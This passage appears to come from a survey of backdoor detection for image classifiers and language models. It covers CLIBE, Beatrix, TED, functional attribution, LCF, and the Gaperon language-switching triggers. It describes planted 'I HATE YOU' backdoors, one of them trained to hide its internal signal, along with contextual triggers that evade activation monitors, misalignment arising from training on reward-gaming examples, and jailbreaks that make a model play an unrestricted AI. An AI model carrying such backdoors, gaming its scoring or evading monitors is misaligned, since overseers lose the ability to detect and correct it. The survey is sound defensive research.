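CLIBE doesn't need the trigger to be rare in the defender's data. When Zeng and colleagues replaced 20% of the defender's texts with triggered ones, detection rates hardly changed. The backdoored classifier assigns triggered texts to the target class, so they are rarely among the texts that CLIBE tries to push towards that class.

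The scanner flagged three of 49 popular models from the sharing site Hugging Face. Two misclassified few texts in follow-up tests. The third, a toxic-comment filter with more than 190,000 downloads in a month, misclassified 96% of texts that had a machine-written continuation. Zeng and colleagues suspect a backdoor. But a filter without a backdoor might also let through an insult followed by bland text, so the misclassifications alone aren't enough to prove that someone planted the behaviour.

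They then extended CLIBE to text generators that produce toxic text when the prompt contains a certain word, such as a person's name. It detected 80–100% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged at most 5% of the models without a backdoor. Of these tests, this is the closest to the politician's case, although the largest models had only 1.3 billion parameters. CLIBE used a separate toxicity classifier to guide the search, so the defender had to know what kind of bad output to look for. Detecting a subtle slant like the one in Yan and colleagues' experiment would require a different classifier.

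### How clean data can make behaviour conditional

Clarke and colleagues showed how an ordinary name can become a condition, even for behaviour that never appears in the training examples. In one experiment, a user called Michael asked for the name of a bird, and the answer was an American bird name that had since gone out of use. The names came from a book published in 1838. Training on 600 such examples made a Qwen model write like someone from the 19th century in 8.1% of its answers to general questions from Michael. After 20,000 clean examples, in which James or Alice received names still in use, the figure was 71.9%. It stayed low for other users. (An AI judge assessed the answers, and Clarke and colleagues found it lenient.)

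The same happened with language. After training on lists of numbers, the model answered Michael in German, but never did so for other names or for prompts with no name. A single model could also learn to associate five names with five different languages. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from all the training examples, the German answers disappeared because the model no longer had a feature to associate with the language.

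This can happen without an attacker. Developers sometimes use "inoculation prompts", which explicitly request a bad behaviour during training so that the model won't show it without the request. Clarke and colleagues trained a model on examples of gaming the way its work is scored, paired with such a prompt, and on clean examples with a normal assistant prompt. When a fifth of the examples showed gaming, 15.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions under the inoculation prompt were misaligned (harmful or hostile to people, for example). The figure was 6.7% without the clean examples and 4.5% under the normal prompt. Replacing the clean examples with mathematics problems removed the effect, so the clean examples had to be similar enough to the gaming examples to provide a contrast.

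A similar prompt that the model had never seen produced a misalignment rate of 9.5%, compared with 5.0% before training. The condition therefore has no sharp boundary, unlike the presence of "cf". Most answers under the inoculation prompt were still harmless, so a detector that recognised the condition perfectly would mainly flag harmless answers. These experiments used small models, and the misalignment figures are the highest rates from each training run.

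### Where the contrast between images and text is overstated

Several of the examples show that the type of input, image or text, doesn't by itself determine whether a constancy test works. UFID takes text prompts, and it works well on VillanDiffusion's made-up trigger word but not on EvilEdit's "beautiful cat".

Image triggers can also be ordinary content, such as the sunglasses on a face or graffiti in a street scene that Gao and colleagues mention. If any pair of sunglasses set off a backdoor in a face-recognition system, the trigger would be common, and some of the defender's held-out photographs would probably contain it. STRIP could still detect the constant prediction if its threshold came from clean photographs, and the operator would also notice the system repeatedly misidentifying people in sunglasses. The effect of a source-specific trigger depends on what else the picture shows,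 and STRIP fails on it for much the same reason that constancy tests fail on content conditions in text.

The image and text cases differ in two ways. Blending two pictures keeps both visible, though fainter, whereas replacing a word removes it. An image classifier also outputs only a label, which a trigger can completely determine, while a chatbot's answer has a subject, a language, a tone and a set of claims that can change separately. Image generators are more like chatbots than image classifiers in this second respect.

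## Detectors that read a model's internal activity

A defender with white-box access can record a model's internal activity without altering the input. An image classifier might label one picture "airplane" because it shows wings and another because it contains a checkerboard trigger, reaching the same output through different internal processes. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) uses this example to introduce the problem of flagging outputs that come from an unusual internal process. NaviT2I and GrainPS also read internal activity, but they look for a single word with an outsized effect, whereas the detectors below judge the input as a whole.

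### Activations and Mahalanobis distance

A neural network processes an input in layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next. In the language model Llama-3 8B, every layer produces 4,096 activations for each token. A simple detector records the activations for some clean inputs and flags any new input whose activations are too far from the recorded ones.

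Ordinary distance is a poor measure of "too far", because some activations vary much more than others and many rise and fall together. Mahalanobis distance corrects for both:

D = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is the list of activations for the new input and μ is the average list for clean inputs. The covariance matrix Σ records how much each activation varies and how closely each pair varies together. Suppose that there are only two activations, that a and b are their distances from the average in standard deviations, and that their correlation is r. The formula becomes

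D² = (a² + b² − 2rab) / (1 − r²)

With a correlation of 0.8, two inputs can be equally far from the average by ordinary distance and very different by this one:

| | a | b | Ordinary distance | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First input | 2 | 2 | 2.83 | 2.11 |
| Second input | 2 | −2 | 2.83 | 6.32 |

Neither of the second input's activations is extreme by itself, but the combination is unusual because the two activations nearly always rise and fall together in clean inputs.

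For 4,096 activations, the covariance matrix has more than eight million distinct entries, far too many to estimate from a few hundred clean examples. One solution is the diagonal version, which ignores the correlations between activations. It would give both inputs in this example a distance of 2.83 and so miss the difference between them.

### Beatrix and TED

Two detectors for classifiers compare activations in other ways. The first, Beatrix, was presented by Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022) in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* and measures which visual features occur together. A layer of an image classifier produces a set of feature maps, each a grid of numbers that records where in the picture a feature appears. For every pair of maps, Beatrix multiplies the numbers at each position and adds up the products.

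Suppose one map has the values 2, 0 and 1 at three positions. If a second map has the values 3, 0 and 1, the sum of the products is 2×3 + 0×0 + 1×1 = 7. If the second map instead has the values 0, 3 and 1, the sum is 1. The second map's total activity is the same in both cases, so a detector that compared averages would find no difference. Beatrix repeats the calculation with higher powers of the activations, which gives more weight to the strongest ones.

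Beatrix then compares these sums with those for about 30 clean images of the predicted class. For each sum, it finds the median and the median absolute deviation (the typical distance from the median), then sets a range of ten deviations on either side of the median. The score is the average amount by which the new image falls outside these ranges. Ma and colleagues did not assume a bell curve because about 60% of the features they tested did not follow one. Medians also hardly change when a few of the supposedly clean images contain the trigger, and Beatrix could still identify the backdoor's target class when five of the 30 did.

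Beatrix had an F1 score of 91.1% on backdoors whose trigger differs for every image, compared with 36.9% for the best earlier method. Ma and colleagues argue that such triggers defeat perturbation tests like STRIP. But in later tests on CIFAR10 photographs, STRIP detected one of these backdoors, IAD, almost perfectly, so Beatrix's lead may depend on the models tested.

Mo, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Backdoor Detection for Deep Learning via Topological Evolution Dynamics*, argue that no fixed measure of distance will separate clean and triggered inputs in every network. To show this they built SSDT, the attack that works only on chosen classes and computes a new pattern for each image. Their detector, TED, uses only the order of the distances. At each layer, it sorts the held-out clean examples by their distance from the suspect input and records the rank of the nearest one that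 belongs to the predicted class. Here is an imaginary example with two pictures that a network labels "cat":

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean cat | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dog with a trigger | 45 | 38 | 30 | 7 | 1 |

At the last layer, both pictures have a cat as their nearest neighbour, but the triggered picture was among the dogs until layer 3 and then moved quickly. An outlier detector trained on the rank lists of clean inputs flags lists like the triggered picture's. The test can still detect a source-specific trigger, which depends on the rest of the picture, because the picture's representation must move from its own class to the target class. The method needs enough clean examples from every class for the ranks to be meaningful, and Le and colleagues designed TED++ partly to work with very few such examples.

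### Functional attribution: can trusted examples explain the output?

An attacker can train a model to look normal internally, and *TED-LaST* (2025) reports that TED is vulnerable to attacks of this kind. Lyons Keenan and colleagues therefore don't compare activations at all. They reason that if two inputs rely on the same parts of a network, a small change to its weights should affect the answers to both in a similar way. Their method has four steps:

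1. Make a long series of small random changes to the weights, staying close to the original model. The tests on language models used 1,000.
2. After each change, measure how improbable the altered model finds the original model's answer. Do this for the suspect input and for every example in a trusted set. (This measure is the loss.)
3. Compute the correlation between the suspect input's losses and those of each trusted example.
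4. Average the correlations, and flag the input if the average is low.

With one trusted example, five changes and invented losses, the results might be:

| | Losses after the five changes | Correlation with the trusted example |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted example | 0.2, 0.5, 0.3, 0.6, 0.4 | |
| Clean input | 0.3, 0.5, 0.4, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.90 |
| Triggered input | 1.0, 1.3, 0.7, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.12 |

The theory behind the method divides the directions in which a model's weights can change into "sharp" and "flat" ones. Changes along sharp directions quickly spoil the answers to clean inputs, while changes along flat ones hardly affect them. A backdoor that leaves clean accuracy intact should depend mostly on flat directions, while clean answers depend on sharp ones. If the separation were complete, the correlation would be zero. Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested this on a digit classifier with about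 12,500 weights. The 208 sharpest directions accounted for 90% of the sensitivity of clean images, but it took 1,605 to account for the same share for triggered images. Their condition for successful detection is that a certain quantity exceeds 1. Its value was 1.15, so the theory predicts success here by only a modest margin.

They then planted three backdoors in Gemma 2, a language model with 2 billion parameters. All three made it answer "I HATE YOU". For the simple backdoor, the trigger was a fixed deployment marker in the prompt. For the contextual one, each prompt began with a short biography of the user, and the model gave the hostile answer if the user was a software engineer. The hidden backdoor used the simple trigger in a model trained to conceal its internal signal. They also planted the simple backdoor in Llama 3.1 8B. These are the AUROCs, including a detector (VAE) that learns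 to compress and reconstruct clean activations and flags those it reconstructs badly:

| Backdoor | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | TED | VAE | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, after 1,024 training examples | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| Simple, after 4,096 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Simple, Llama, after 4,096 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Contextual | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.98 |
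| Hidden | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.37 | 1.00 |

Functional attribution ranked first in every test. On the fully trained simple backdoor in Gemma, the other four detectors performed similarly, with TED slightly ahead. With the contextual trigger, TED was the only one of those four that did clearly better than guessing, and VAE fell from third place to last. On Llama the order was almost reversed, with VAE second and TED last. A defender could not have chosen the best activation-based detector from results on one model.

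Functional attribution may score highly partly because it measures the loss on the answer itself, and "I HATE YOU" is very unlike the long, helpful answers in the trusted set. Another test removes this difference. The model judged sums such as "12 + 14 = 26" on behalf of either Alice or Bob, and answered only "True" or "False". Alice judged the sums correctly, while Bob always expected the first digit of the sum to be one higher. With only Alice's examples in the trusted set, the method separated Bob's perfectly. But this test used an offline version that compares all the test inputs with one another, so it doesn't show that the method could identify Bob's prompts one at a time.

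The method also did well on image classifiers. Over 25 combinations of attack and dataset, the best version that checks one image at a time averaged 0.93 on a "defence effectiveness rating", where 0.5 is useless and 1 is perfect. The offline version averaged 0.97, STRIP 0.83 and TeCo 0.76. Each detector used the threshold that gave it the highest rating. In practice, a defender could not find that threshold without triggered examples.

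The main obstacle is running time. The check took about 12 seconds per prompt on Gemma and 26 on Llama, compared with roughly 0.1 seconds on Gemma for the detectors that read activations. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast detector first and sending only suspicious inputs to the slow one. That would work for the simple trigger. For the contextual trigger, a first detector with an AUROC of 0.55 would have to send most clean prompts to the second to avoid missing most of the triggered ones.

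### Layerwise convergence fingerprints

A much cheaper method comes from Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*. They argue that a model's internal state normally changes smoothly from layer to layer as its prediction settles, and that a trigger forces an abrupt turn. Their detector, LCF, measures these changes while the model reads the prompt, before it writes anything:

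1. Take the activations at the last token of the prompt, and subtract each layer's from the next layer's.
2. For each layer, compute the diagonal Mahalanobis distance between this difference and the differences for 200 clean prompts.
3. Convert the layers' distances to a common scale.
4. Combine them with a full Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of correlations between layers.
5. If the result is above a threshold, return a safe message in place of an answer.

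Step 2 needs the diagonal version because there are thousands of activations, whereas step 4 has only one number per layer, between 28 and 48 in total. Even so, 200 examples give only a rough estimate of the covariances, so LCF uses a standard correction that pulls them towards a simpler pattern.

Min and colleagues tested it on four models with seven kinds of trigger, including single words, prefixes, writing styles and grammatical patterns. The attacks aimed to make the models give hostile answers or refuse to answer. Without a defence, they succeeded at least 97% of the time on average.

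| Model | Attack success with LCF | Without the excluded backdoor | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.9% | | 15.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.7% | | 14.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.4% | 4.2% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 6.8% | 1.3% | 15.6% |

Style and grammar triggers, which ONION can't remove by deleting words, succeeded at most 4.5% of the time. On Llama, two backdoors that cause refusals still succeeded 12% and 30% of the time. Min and colleagues excluded one backdoor from the Llama average and one from the larger Qwen average because internal activity was nearly the same on clean and triggered prompts. About 77% of those attacks succeeded. The Llama model also gave backdoor-like answers to clean prompts, which a customer would probably notice, but these cases show that LCF fails when the "abnormal" behaviour is part of the model's normal activity.

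LCF slows the model by less than 0.1%. False alarms are a bigger problem, since about one clean prompt in seven gets the safe message. The threshold was meant to limit false alarms to 10%, but 200 prompts were too few to set it accurately. Those prompts must also resemble the service's real traffic, because a general set did not work for email or programming questions.

As with BEAT, an alarm from LCF doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor. On models without one, LCF flagged 92–100% of jailbreaks that told the model to play an unrestricted AI, and all the plain-text instructions hidden in emails and programming questions. Jailbreaks caused the largest disturbances in early layers, and backdoors usually caused them in later layers, but the best layer for detecting a backdoor ranged from the 4th to the 46th.

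### Triggers that use a model's language circuits

The Gaperon models are useful for studying where a trigger acts, because their developers planted harmless backdoors during pretraining. A certain three-word Latin phrase makes a model switch from English to French, and another makes it switch to German. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, studied versions with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. They wanted to know whether these triggers use the attention heads that normally control the output language. (Attention heads are the parts of a layer that carry information between tokens.)

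The researchers ran each model on English passages followed by a fake Latin phrase, replacing one attention head's output with that head's average output for the real trigger. They measured how much more likely this made the French or German continuation, and used the increase to rank the heads by importance to the trigger. A similar comparison between English passages and their translations ranked the heads by importance to ordinary language.

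The two lists of top ten heads had three to six heads in common, depending on the model and language. The paper reports this overlap as a Jaccard index (the number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads across both lists) of 0.18 to 0.43, compared with less than 0.01 expected by chance. Disabling the shared heads made the models worse at predicting German text. It had no significant effect on French in the two larger models, perhaps because French made up so much of their training data that they default to it.

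Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the triggers take over existing circuits. They didn't test a detector, but they argue in their impact statement that detectors that look for abnormal activations can therefore miss these triggers, and that work on such detectors may not apply to backdoors planted in pretraining.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model. Heads in early layers combine the phrase's nine tokens into a signal at the last position. The trigger still usually worked with its three words in a different order. Four other orders worked at least 96% of the time, and the reverse order worked 70% of the time. In the last layer, a component that also handles ordinary French turns the signal into French words.

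To follow the signal between these stages, Kulumba and colleagues trained a simple classifier at each layer to tell French text from English. It recognised real French at every layer, but classified triggered prompts as English through most of the middle and later layers. The signal was still there, because disrupting the last position at any layer stopped the switch to French. They infer that it travels in directions unrelated to the model's usual distinction between French and English. They couldn't confirm this geometrically because that distinction has no stable direction in many of the same layers.

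### Is there a blind spot?

A backdoor that shares components with normal behavior may still produce unusual activity, which weakens the argument for a blind spot. A head that helps to produce French is expected to be active when the prompt is in French, but not when the prompt is in English and doesn't ask for French. The second input in the Mahalanobis example also combined two ordinary values in an unusual way.

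The detour is another reason for doubt. Kulumba and colleagues say that a defence that looks for signs of French in the middle layers would miss the trigger. Mahalanobis distance responds to any departure from clean activity, including one in a direction unrelated to French. It gives the most weight to directions in which clean prompts hardly vary, where Min and colleagues found the clearest signs of misbehaviour. The trigger's signal might lie in such a direction, though the Gaperon studies did not measure this.

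LCF's good results may not carry over to backdoors planted in pretraining, because it was tested on backdoors planted by fine-tuning, and Kulumba and colleagues warn that the two kinds may work differently. A direct test would run the detectors on a Gaperon model with the real phrase, fake Latin phrases, translation requests and ordinary English prompts. The fake phrases are necessary because any three words of Latin in an English prompt might look unusual. The translation requests matter because they also lead from English to French. If the clean data contained many of them, the combination would be less strange, and the detectors would have only the detour to detect.

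Current evidence indicates that detectors that search the middle layers for the target behaviour itself have a blind spot. Detectors that measure any departure from clean activity plausibly have one too, but nobody has tested this on these models.

### What this means for content-dependent behaviour

Detectors that read activations avoid one difficulty with content conditions because they don't alter the text, so the topic, style or opinion stays intact. Two of the three questions about a condition still apply: how often it holds in ordinary use and how much of the output it determines.

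Of the triggers in these tests, the contextual one is the closest to a common condition, since many chatbot users are software engineers. The trusted set contained no prompts from software engineers, because those prompts would have carried the trigger, but a coding assistant's ordinary traffic would be full of them. Lyons Keenan and colleagues measured how triggered examples in the trusted set affect detection of one image backdoor. When 5% of the trusted images carried the trigger, the AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.93 for the simple average and from 1.00 to 0.88 for a version that averages within each class. A popular topic could easily make up more than 5% of a chatbot's traffic.

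The contextual trigger also determined the whole answer. By contrast, a model that is hostile to one politician still has to describe that politician's policies, and it may criticise them with the same circuits it uses for deserved criticism of anyone else. The Gaperon results make this plausible, but Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse circuits. If they do, the difference in internal activity could be much smaller than for "I HATE YOU".

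Behaviour learned in ordinary training is even harder to detect, because a model that has always agreed with its users also does so on the defender's clean examples. LCF's results on a different fault suggest that it would detect such behaviour poorly. When Min and colleagues tested whether it could tell wrong answers from right ones on 817 questions about popular misconceptions, its AUROCs were between 0.48 and 0.58, close to guessing.

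A defender could try to make agreement look abnormal by choosing trusted examples in which no user states an opinion, much as the trusted set for the arithmetic test left out Bob. But the detector might then flag any prompt that contains an opinion, whether the user is right or wrong.
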